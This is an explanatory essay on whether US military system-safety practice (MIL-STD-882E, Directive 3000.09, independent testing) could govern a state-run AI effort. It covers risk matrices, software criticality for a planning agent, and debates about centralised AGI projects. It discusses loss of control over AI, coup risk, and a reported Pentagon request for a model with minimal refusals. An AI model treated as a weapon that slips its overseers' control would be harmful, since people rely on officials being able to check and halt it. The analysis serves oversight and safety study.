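# Military System Safety and Weapons Testing as a Model for Government-Run AI

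## What would a defense-run AI effort be, and which safety traditions would it bring?

The US Department of Defense has spent decades buying machines that can kill their own operators, and it has developed a discipline with three main parts for controlling them. Engineers follow a standard, MIL-STD-882, to find a system's dangers and decide who must sign for the remaining risks. Officials apply Directive 3000.09 to weapons that choose their own targets. An independent office oversees tests in which ordinary troops use a weapon before it enters full production. Most of this practice developed around aircraft, missiles, ships and vehicles. Whether it would make a government AI effort safe is a separate question that now has practical consequences.

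In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, recounts both and thinks the nuclear comparison is misdirecting policy. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take over AI companies because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. People debating these plans often assume that the state would be more careful than a company, because it already looks after nuclear weapons, or more reckless, because it is racing a rival. Both assumptions need checking against the procedures that defense officials would bring.

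### Three forms of defense-run AI

The department could train its own frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time), adapt models that companies have already trained, or build models into weapons and command systems. Adapted and built-in models already exist, and many are both.

There is no public sign that the department has trained a frontier model of its own. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes that the United States is a leading customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Many proposals nonetheless concern a model trained by the state. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for example, analyzes a scenario in which the US government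 takes direct control of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.

Adapting commercial models, however, has become routine. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes of their models, and OpenAI's deal was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). On unclassified networks, staff use the models through the GenAI.mil platform, which had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the department opened special versions of ChatGPT and Grok to those workers around the start of September.

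Some of these users can do more than others. In an agentic system, a model with tools, memory and a goal chooses its own sequence of actions, which raises harder safety questions than a chat window does. In July 2026, members of the GenAI.mil task force were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. But in September, an official with access to the platform complained of being unable to build any, and said that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes on a home computer. Both accounts come from *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

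Adaptation can also remove safeguards, such as the training companies give their models to refuse some requests. Biddle obtained a contract document in which the department sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon deny agreeing to the clause and call the document a draft. A government lawyer told Biddle that it was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. The document is therefore good evidence that the department wanted a model with few refusals, but poor evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

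The best-known case of a model inside a command system is the Maven Smart System, which many US targeting operations now use. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes it as combining data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web with AI tools, including large language models, that turn the data into targeting recommendations. Commanders have used Maven for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Taxpayers paid for its development, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier, and that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster.

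The forms therefore overlap. A model closely related to the one that drafts memos on GenAI.mil may help rank targets in Maven, and a safety procedure that starts from the intended use will treat the two very differently. Toh and Mullins argue that because the military mostly rents its AI, it has limited capacity to oversee the models, algorithms and data behind its decisions. An effort can be defense-run in the sense that officers direct how a model is used, even if nobody in uniform can examine how it came to behave as it does.

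### The basic vocabulary

Suppose the Army wants a driverless truck to carry supplies around a desert base. Dust can blind the truck's cameras. This is a hazard, meaning a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness, damage to equipment or property, or harm to the environment. Here, it might be the truck running over a mechanic. Engineers distinguish hazards from mishaps because they can work on a hazard before anyone gets hurt. They might add radar that works in dust, or program the truck to stop whenever its cameras can't detect the road. Some risk will remain, and an official of a specified rank then formally decides whether to proceed despite it. This decision is called risk acceptance.

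Suppose also that the specification requires the truck to stop within ten meters when a person-sized object blocks its path. Engineers drive the truck at a dummy and measure the stopping distance. This is verification, which checks a system against its specification. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need. A truck that brakes for every blowing plastic bag could pass verification but fail validation, because the supplies would always arrive late.

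During design, the program (the office and contractors responsible for the truck) runs developmental tests to find faults and check specifications, often on a closed track with the engineers standing by. Operational testing comes later. Typical soldiers use a production-representative truck, one that matches what the factory will deliver, under realistic conditions. They drive it at night, short of sleep, in dust, and with the radio jammed. A truck that did well on the track may do badly in these conditions even if no part of it has broken.

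### The three traditions

System safety is the oldest of the three and the closest to engineering. Its practitioners look for hazards early, remove or reduce them, and have a named official accept whatever risk is left. The Department of Defense applies the process to software as well as hardware, at every stage of a system's life. *MIL-STD-882E*, the current edition of the department's standard, sorts the work into management, analysis, evaluation and verification tasks. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec dates its latest change to September 27, 2023. The department acknowledges that the method is not ready for AI. With autonomous systems and AI features on the way, its engineers call it "imperative to further develop and optimize the system safety engineering discipline".

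The second tradition is policy on autonomy in weapons. Directive 3000.09, which defense officials first issued in 2012, covers autonomous weapon systems, defined as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. System safety engineers worry chiefly about accidents, but the officials behind the directive also worried about who exercises judgment over the use of force, a question that can arise even when a weapon works as designed. Nguyen and Horowitz note that a presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive.

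Independent operational testing is as much a political arrangement as a technical one. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after years of complaint that the military services were evaluating their own weapons. The arrangement reflects a suspicion that people whose careers depend on a weapon are poor judges of whether it works. The office oversees testing for the Secretary of Defense, and its director also reports to Congress.

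### Would a state project be safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state effort in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running an AGI project in some form. The form he has in mind is looser than nationalization. The leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, and their tie to the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. (The department has so far gone the other way. Michael's stated aim is to buy from several competing suppliers.)

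Aschenbrenner's safety argument is mostly about who should have authority over superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. He writes that AI companies are startups under commercial pressure and have not shown the competence or seriousness it would demand. Competition could push all of them to race, whereas a merged project could use some of its lead over China to solve safety problems. He adds that the state is restrained by courts, checks and balances, and officers who refuse illegal orders, and that these restraints have held for centuries. Security is another reason, because he doubts that a private company could keep Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. If China stole them, the American lab's precautions would no longer protect anyone.

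Aschenbrenner says nothing about system safety, weapons directives or operational testing. He is also far less hopeful than his reputation suggests. His main claim is that the project will happen, and he writes, "I'm not confident that a government project would be competent" to handle the dangers. He expects the critical year to be less like careful evaluation and "more like fighting a war". In his example, measurements of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it does what its makers intend) look ambiguous, and the leadership must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months just as intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights. Under MIL-STD-882, this would be a risk acceptance decision, though one made with hardly any data and under pressure to decide quickly. Aschenbrenner gives a reason to want a chain of command, but he doesn't explain how the people in it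 would know what risks they were accepting.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined whether Western AGI projects should be merged into one. Its researchers call the work a rough note, and it does not focus on military control. They find it very unclear whether one project would be better than several, but their best guess is that it would be worse on balance because it would concentrate power and make a coup easier.

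Forethought's researchers think a single project would both help and harm safety. It would end the race between Western companies, but it would also end the useful side of competition, in which rivals scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose malpractice. A larger lead over China would not necessarily make the project more cautious, they point out, because politicians who justify the merger by the need to beat China may find it harder to slow down when it matters most. Their verdict depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is under 10 percent, and they say a higher estimate could change it. *An international project to develop AGI*, a later proposal by a Forethought researcher, does favor a monopoly on AGI, but an international one with arrangements to keep the leading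 country from becoming a dictatorship.

Doubts about whether the military can control advanced technology predate ChatGPT. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argues that complex, opaque, novel and interacting technologies will produce accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage, and that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions. Military superiority does not help, because deterring attacks does not prevent accidents. Danzig adds that nobody can reliably estimate the risks. If he is right, this is a particular problem for system safety, because an official who accepts a risk needs some idea of its size.

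Danzig also finds little reassurance in the usual promise to keep a human "in the loop". He explained why in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018). Commanders now get most of their information from screens, which show data that computers have already collected and merged, so a person who approves a strike based on that information is not an independent check on the machine. Testing has limits too, he said, because a military can't rehearse an enemy's surprises the way a company can try out a self-driving car on public roads. He wants designers to plan for failure and recovery from the start, and to use red teams (outsiders whose job is to find flaws) to guard against groupthink.

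None of this makes Danzig an opponent of military AI or an admirer of companies. He expects other countries' safety standards to be "less ambitious and less well funded than ours". In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the department has had its wake-up call about AI and now needs to "get out of bed". He compares the US military with full control, while Aschenbrenner compares the state with a startup. A reader could accept both comparisons and conclude that a government project would do better than a startup but still lose control of something important.

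The disagreement stems from an older one among scholars of accidents. According to normal accidents theory, serious failures are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack. High reliability theorists reply that some organizations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents, thanks to training, redundancy and a habit of reporting small errors. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces existing research on military technology to this debate and shifts attention to how the military buys and develops its software. This shift is helpful here because the three traditions apply mostly to purchasing and development.

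### Three tests

General impressions of the state's character will not settle much, so each tradition should face the same three questions.

A strict rule may not apply to a given system. According to GlobalSpec's summary, MIL-STD-882E applies when a solicitation or contract requires it, and if the contract names no specific tasks, only two sections are mandatory. A model that the department rents by subscription might never come under such a contract. It is also unclear from the definition alone whether Directive 3000.09 covers a platform like Maven, which recommends targets and leaves the firing to people.

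A safety test yields useful evidence if a dangerous system would probably fail it. Driving a truck at a dummy meets this condition because a truck with bad brakes will hit the dummy. Someone has to specify an equivalent test for a general-purpose model, and completing and signing a form does not provide one.

Good evidence can't stop a program if the people who hold it can only advise. It matters who has the authority to halt work, what rank they hold, whether a superior can overrule them, and whether anyone outside the department would find out. Aschenbrenner's three-month delay would be a hard test of that authority, because an official would have to hold back the country's most important project on an ambiguous measurement while a rival appeared to be catching up.

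## How does MIL-STD-882 turn a hazard into a decision?

Engineers who follow MIL-STD-882 rate each hazard they find on two scales, look for fixes in a set order, check that the fixes work, and then ask an official to accept the remaining risk. The method grew out of missile accidents in the early 1960s.

### From missile silos to a standard

The Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and blamed most of the accidents on pilots. It could not blame pilots when its first intercontinental missiles exploded. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson traces system safety to one of those missiles, the Atlas F. Within 18 months of the 71 missiles becoming operational, four exploded in their silos. In one silo, engineers had designed the elevator's counterweights only for raising a fueled missile, forgetting that crews would also have to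 lower one. The drive failed in the last five feet of the descent, the missile fell, and the explosion widened the 40-foot silo to about 100 feet. In another, a test went ahead against the safety engineer's advice despite dangerous levels of oxygen, and fire destroyed the missile.

At the time, each designer was responsible for the safety of his own part, and problems between parts went unnoticed. The Air Force published its first system safety specification in 1962, and the Minuteman missile became the first weapon with a formal safety program in its contract. The Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882 in June 1969.

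The standard has varied in strength. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry abolished military standards in favor of commercial ones. No commercial equivalent existed, and by Leveson's account 882 returned in "a watered-down form". The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), known as 882D, supports that description. It omits the detailed task descriptions of earlier editions and labels the severity and probability scales "suggested". The 2012 edition, 882E, restored the tasks, added rules for software, and made the scales mandatory unless officials formally approve a tailored version.

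A September 2023 change notice added harm to civilians to what MIL-STD-882 covers. Lori Hales explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023) that a departmental plan had called for safety reviews to consider features such as aborting a weapon after launch or adjusting its explosive yield. Because a weapon can kill civilians while working as designed, the notice extended the standard somewhat beyond accidents.

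Hales also describes a search for an industry standard to replace 882E. The working group considered 31 candidates, found one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it. That standard had no mandatory risk matrix or contractually binding wording, and it did not require approval before people were exposed to a hazard. By October 2024 the Department of Defense had counted 62 gaps in 882E and was considering an 882F, with an 882G to follow. The 2023 version remains in use. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), a set of local rules for an Air Force test center, cites it throughout.

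### A bomb rack in eight steps

In this example, an attack aircraft's racks release bombs on an electrical signal. Ground crews stand under the bombs to load them, about 4,000 times over each aircraft's life. The aircraft and its failure rates are invented, but the steps and thresholds come from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the text of MIL-STD-882E.

**Step 1 is to document the approach.** The program manager, the government official responsible for the aircraft, agrees with the contractor on how they will handle hazards and who will accept which risks. They set up a hazard tracking system, a log of each hazard from discovery to sign-off. Both sides can see it, and the government keeps rights to the data.

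**The second step is to identify hazards.** Engineers examine the aircraft's hardware and software, the people who handle it, its intended use and its surroundings, from first design to disposal. They also study mishaps with similar equipment. In this case they find that stray voltage could open a rack during loading and drop a bomb on a loader.

**Step 3: assess the risk.** Engineers choose a severity category from the worst of three kinds of loss.

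| Severity | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people possibly hospitalized | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | At least one lost work day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
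| 4. Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

They then choose a probability level. The numbers below are examples from an appendix. Programs without good data may instead use verbal descriptions such as "likely to occur often in the life of an item". Severity and probability together give the risk level.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
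| A. Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E. Improbable (under 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F. Eliminated (cannot occur) | None | None | None | None |

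A falling bomb can kill, so the severity is Catastrophic. Suppose we estimate, using tests and records from older racks, that one such mishap occurs per 200,000 loadings. For an aircraft loaded 4,000 times, the probability is about 4,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.02. This is level B, which combined with Catastrophic severity makes the risk High. In a fleet of 300 aircraft, we would expect about six of these mishaps.

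**Step 4: list possible fixes.** The standard ranks five kinds of fix from most to least effective, and engineers work down the ranking:

- Remove the hazard by choosing a different design. A rack with no electrical release would do this, but the pilot couldn't drop bombs with it.
- Alter the design to make the mishap rarer or milder. Engineers could route the release wiring away from other circuits.
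- Add a safety device. An interlock could cut power to the rack whenever the aircraft's weight is on its wheels.
- Add a warning, such as a light that comes on when the rack has power.
- Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Loaders could follow a checklist that has them insert a pin to lock the rack.

Programs should avoid relying only on signage, procedures, training and protective equipment when a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical. No amount of training or warning can move a hazard to level F, because that level is only for hazards that have been eliminated.

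**Step 5 is to reduce the risk.** The team weighs cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and chooses the new wiring, the interlock and the pin. If the wiring makes stray signals ten times rarer, the probability falls to 0.002, which is level C and still High. Adding an interlock that fails once in 100 times lowers it further to 0.00002, which is level D and Serious. Adding a pin that loaders forget once in 100 times lowers it to 0.0000002, which is level E and Medium.

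The final multiplication is suspect because it assumes that people forget the pin independently of the interlock's failures. Maintenance crews under pressure might neglect both. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex puts human error in safety-critical work at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and its engineers can't claim a probability below level C for a major safeguard that depends on human action. Under that rule, the pin would not lower the assessed probability any further, and the risk would stay Serious.

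**Step 6: verify and validate the fixes.** Engineers inspect production aircraft to confirm that they have the new wiring. They also apply stray voltages to test whether the interlock stops them. To show with 95 percent confidence that the interlock fails less than once in 100 times, they would need about 300 trials without a failure.

**In step 7, an official of the right rank accepts the remaining risk.** The official must sign before anyone stands under a loaded rack, including during tests. The log records the decision, and the government keeps the supporting documents for the life of the system.

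**Step 8: manage the risk for the rest of the system's life.** The program office keeps the log open and watches for new bombs, new missions, software updates and mishaps. If the risk turns out to be higher than engineers thought, someone must accept it again. Under a broader rule in a briefing published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration and operating environment. After a major change to the aircraft, someone must therefore decide again whether to accept the risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

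### Who signs

The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), sets the rank of the official who may accept each level of risk. A program manager may accept Medium and Low risks. A Serious risk goes to an official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs. A High risk goes to the component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a military service, or to the defense acquisition executive above. For the bomb rack, the new wiring and interlock move the decision down one rank.

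These titles are changing. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that program executive offices would become portfolio acquisition executives (Lopez, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, 2026). The Air Force made the change on July 4, 2026 (AFACPO, *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*, 2026).

Every official in this chain is responsible for buying weapons, and so has a reason to want the program to go ahead. The main check on these officials is the user representative, who speaks for the people exposed to the risk. This representative must hold a rank equivalent to the signing official's and must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. For Medium and Low risks, the representative takes part, but the program manager does not need their formal concurrence.

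MIL-STD-882 defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the proper authority is willing to accept without further fixes. It sets no upper limit on that risk. A High rating makes the decision more visible and moves it up the hierarchy, but the component acquisition executive can still accept the risk.

Local rules can also reduce the levels of approval. At Arnold, the center's commander accepts High risks to its facilities and activities without consulting anyone outside the center. Two higher safety offices are notified after the decision, within five working days.

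### Does the method suit only well-specified hardware?

The critics' suspicion is reasonable, since the method began with missiles and many of its examples involve explosives and wiring. But system safety engineers start from the harm rather than the specification. They developed the discipline partly because machines that met their specifications kept failing.

Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Each component worked as specified, but the landing-leg sensors interacted badly with the software that shut down the descent engines. A reliability engineer, who looks for parts that break, could have approved every component. Leveson adds that in most software-related accidents the software does exactly what its designers intended, so making it meet its requirements more reliably does little for safety. She also argues that safety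 is a property of the whole system, so an engineer can measure how reliable a valve is but can't call it safe without knowing what it connects to.

This is a good starting point for AI. No specification covers all of a language model's behavior, but people can still name harms, such as a false targeting recommendation, and work backward to what might cause them. The preference for removing hazards over warning people about them also applies to AI. A program that responds to a model's errors mainly by telling officers to double-check its output is relying on the weakest kind of fix.

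The first difficulty in applying the standard to AI is its definition of a "system" as the hardware, software, people and other resources needed to perform "a designated function within a stated environment with specified results". A bomb rack fits this definition easily, but a general-purpose model has no single designated function, and users of a platform like GenAI.mil invent new ones every day. Engineers could analyze one use at a time, which would work reasonably well for a targeting tool, but they couldn't list the hazards of uses nobody has thought of yet.

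Engineers also find many hazards by studying earlier mishaps and similar equipment, but new technology has fewer of both. Leveson recommends analysis because engineers can't wait for experience to accumulate. But she warns that many older techniques fit software poorly. One is the fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers developed fault trees for systems like Minuteman, and Leveson writes that attempts to apply methods from that era to modern software have had "only partial success". A speaker at a 2023 NDIA event noted that 882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning.

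Leveson estimates that designers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions early, before detailed design. When the department adapts a commercial model, the company has already made most of those decisions. The department then can't make the most effective fixes unless it persuades the company to retrain the model, so it has to rely mostly on filters, warnings and instructions to users.

Probability is more of an obstacle to accepting hazards than to finding them. Engineers can remove a hazard without knowing how likely it was to hurt someone. Under Arnold's rules, they can't leave out a hazard just because they can't quantify it. Leveson thinks numbers can even do harm, because a calculation that omits design errors and poor management may make people complacent. She argues that if engineers knew enough about a design error to give it a probability, they would do better to correct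 it.

Acceptance is different because the probability determines who signs. If a hazard could kill, a program manager can accept the risk only when its probability is below one in a million. Otherwise, a more senior official must decide. Showing by testing alone that the rate is that low would take about three million trials without a failure, under conditions that match real use. For hardware, engineers can sometimes avoid running so many trials by testing parts separately and combining the results. The department concedes that they can't do this for software, and 882E uses the software's degree of control over a hazard instead of a failure probability.

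The claim is about half right. Engineers can search for hazards and rank fixes without a complete specification. But accepting a risk requires a bounded system and a believable estimate of its dangers, and both may be missing for a general-purpose model.

### What a risk matrix can hide

The matrix is crude even for hardware. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique of such tables, argues that they can give very different risks the same rating and rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Both faults appear in 882E's numbers.

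Probability level D runs from one in a million to one in a thousand. Two hazards that could each kill one person, with probabilities of 2 in a million and 900 in a million, are both rated Serious and go to the same official, though the second is 450 times as likely to kill. The standard can also give a higher risk rating to the hazard with the lower expected cost. A 0.9 percent chance of losing $900,000 has an expected cost of $8,100 and is rated Medium, while a 2-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million has an expected cost of $20 and is rated Serious.

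The risk level also depends on whether engineers calculate the probability per loading, per aircraft or for the whole fleet. With its new wiring and interlock, the imaginary rack has a 0.00002 chance of a fatal release over one aircraft's life, which is a Serious risk. The chance is 5 in a billion per loading, which is Medium, and 0.006 over the life of all 300 aircraft, which is High. The appendix to 882E allows many bases for the calculation, including missile firings, flight hours and the life of one item. Programs must document their choice, so a careful reviewer could catch a basis chosen to lower the risk level, but the choice alone could move the decision from the top of the service to the program manager.

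The verbal descriptions don't always match the numbers either. The original rack had a 2 percent chance of a mishap in an aircraft's lifetime, which falls in the numerical range for Probable. But a Probable mishap is described as one that "will occur several times in the life of an item", which is far more often than a 2 percent chance implies. An engineer working from the descriptions would more likely choose Remote, which would lower the risk from High to Serious without any change to the rack.

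Dividing a hazard can lower its rating too. A 4-in-a-million chance of a death is Serious, but if engineers log it as five separate hazards with equal chances, each falls below one in a million and becomes Medium. None of the eight steps requires engineers to add the chances back together. The Catastrophic category also has no upper limit. It begins at one death or $10 million in losses, so an accident that kills one loader has the same severity as one that destroys a city. This may be tolerable for a bomb rack, but it is a serious defect for anyone who thinks advanced AI could cause harm on a much larger scale.

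The matrix has defenders, or at least users who know its limits. Arnold's rules acknowledge that its scales are not consistently logarithmic, so one step down in severity does not count the same as one step down in probability. They describe this mismatch as an expression of hazard aversion. On this view, it is reasonable to rate a rare catastrophe above a more likely but smaller loss, because the military cares about more than expected loss. Leveson defends rough judgments on more practical grounds. Early in a design, when changes are cheapest, engineers rarely have better data, and rough judgments are usually adequate for deciding which hazards to tackle first. Programs can also seek approval for a tailored matrix, which might divide the Catastrophic category more finely.

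These replies work well for a tool that sorts a long list of problems, but less well for one that determines who has authority, because a small change in an estimate or a different way of counting can then remove a senior official from the decision.

### When the standard binds

MIL-STD-882E binds a contractor only when a contract requires it. Its two mandatory sections contain the definitions and the eight steps. Its 25 tasks, which include detailed hazard analyses and safety reports, are optional, and the government must name each one it wants in the contract. A contract can therefore cite the standard and still require fairly little safety work.

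DoDI 5000.88 separately directs the department's lead systems engineer on a program to use the 882E method, however little the contractor has agreed to do. That helps only where there is a defense acquisition program, with a program manager and a lead engineer to do the work. Once a commercial model becomes part of such a program, it counts as software under the standard, because the definition includes off-the-shelf products.

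MIL-STD-882E could cover a government laboratory that trained its own model without an outside supplier, because the standard's definition of "contractor" includes government-operated activities that work on defense acquisition programs. But someone would still have to set up the project as an acquisition program and write the standard into its governing documents.

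## What does the standard ask of software, and can a learned model meet it?

If a program applied MIL-STD-882E to a learned model, its engineers would have to treat the model as software. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) defines software as instructions together with the data that let a computer do its work, and a neural network's weights are such data. How much analysis and testing the engineers must do would then depend on how much control the model has over a hazard, rather than on an estimated failure rate.

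### Why software gets no failure rate

Engineers can test a thousand bomb-rack latches until they wear out and break, and the failure rate they measure will apply fairly well to the next latch from the same factory. Software does not wear out. A fault in a program is present in every copy and has no effect until a particular input triggers it. How often that happens depends on where and how people use the program, so a clean record in one aircraft is weak evidence about another. According to 882E, finding the probability that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" and "cannot be based on historical data".

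The standard relies on level of rigor, the depth of analysis and testing that engineers must give a piece of software. Careful work should leave fewer faults, even if nobody can say how many remain. Engineers who finish every required task have good reason to trust the software more, but they can't convert that trust into a failure rate such as one failure in a million hours.

Learned models complicate this because engineers can easily measure a network's error rate on a set of test images. In *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, three Navy engineers compare an AI system to a person doing a critical job (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021). Both need the right training, and the engineers would expect either to succeed most of the time rather than always. This expectation brings back the kind of statistics that 882E rejects for software. The objection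 still applies, because an error rate from test images is reliable only where real conditions resemble the images.

### From control to required work

Engineers first list the system's functions and pick out those that could contribute to a mishap. They assign each of these a control category and combine it with the severity of the mishap, using the same four severity levels as for hardware. The result is a software criticality index from 1, which requires the most safety work, to 5, which requires none.

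| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can safely step in before a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
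| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

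Each index carries a minimum set of tasks, and a risk level that applies if the program leaves any of them undone.

| Index | Required work | Risk level if unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyze requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
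| 4 | Run safety-specific tests | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm that the software has no safety role | None |

Requirements are the written demands on the software. Architecture is how the system divides into parts and how they connect, design is how each part will do its job, and code is the instructions themselves. An index of 1 means that engineers have a lot of work to do before anyone can judge whether the software is dangerous.

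If tasks remain unfinished, the program manager must either pay for them or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk in the last column.

After completing the tasks, engineers must rate any defects they found. An optional appendix to 882E offers criteria that don't require probabilities. Engineers assume that the defect occurs and count the independent interlocks or human actions that would still prevent a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High with none, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. This method suits AI better than much of the standard does, because an engineer can assume that a model will give a wrong answer without knowing why or how often.

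### A planning agent in three settings

An AI agent that plans routes for driverless vehicles carrying soldiers could send a vehicle into an area that friendly artillery is about to shell. Soldiers could die, so the severity of this hazard is Catastrophic.

At first the agent proposes its routes the evening before. The commander's staff compare them with a separate firing plan kept by artillery officers. Gun crews check a tracker of friendly vehicles before they fire, and each vehicle's navigation unit blocks entry to any zone that the artillery has closed. The agent falls in category 3 because it informs a critical decision but has several independent safeguards behind it. Its index is 2, so the engineers must analyze its requirements, architecture and design, and test it in depth.

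A program manager might argue that the agent belongs in category 4 because it only gives advice. The wording of 882E is ambiguous on this point. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible mishaps, yet the matrix also has an entry for category 4 software with Catastrophic consequences. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a paper that accompanied the Navy slides, treats category 3 as the least demanding category available when software supplies safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard. If the manager won the argument, the index would be 3 and the program could omit the design analysis. Unfinished work would count as a Medium risk, which the manager could accept without a superior's approval.

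Then fighting starts, and the commander has 20 seconds to approve each new route. To save time, the unit now runs the firing plan, the vehicle tracker and the map of closed zones through the agent, so an error by the agent could corrupt all of them at once. The nearest fit is category 2, because the commander must act immediately on what the screen shows and a wrong display would allow the mishap. The index becomes 1, even though nobody has altered the agent's weights or its screen. Engineers now have to analyze the code as well, and the risk is High if they don't.

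Finally, the unit lets the agent send routes directly to the vehicles, which is category 1. The index stays at 1, and the required tasks don't change. For a catastrophic hazard, then, the required work increases when the commander loses time and independent information, but not when the commander is removed altogether. For a Critical hazard, the index would go from 3 to 2 to 1. In the catastrophic case, requiring a human to approve every route doesn't reduce the work unless the human has some way to catch a mistake. Danzig made a similar point about officers who approve strikes from screens of merged data.

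This is one of the standard's better features, but it depends on someone noticing the change. The program office's records would probably show a new data link, but they might not show that staff had stopped checking the agent's routes.

### The tasks, applied to a neural network

**Hazard analysis** applies to learned models almost unchanged. Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gaps in the existing method for identifying which functions affect safety, because neither the severity of a mishap nor the software's degree of control depends on whether a function is learned. The engineers working on the planning agent could identify the shelling hazard without examining the model's internals.

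**Requirements analysis** works when engineers can write a clear rule. "No route may enter a closed firing zone" is a good requirement for any planner. "Choose sensible routes" is a poor one, but people often use learned models because they can't write the rule down. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a guide to developmental testing, warns that requirements for autonomous behavior are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. Engineers can also write requirements for the training data, such as how many night images it must contain, but these control the model's behavior only indirectly.

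**Architecture analysis** may be the most useful task, because it lets engineers limit a model they don't understand. They could put a small conventional program between the agent and the vehicles, give it its own feed of closed zones, and have it reject any route that crosses one. This checker would be safety-critical too, but it would be short enough for people to analyze line by line. It would stop only the hazards that someone had described in advance, so it would approve a route that avoided every closed zone but led into an ambush.

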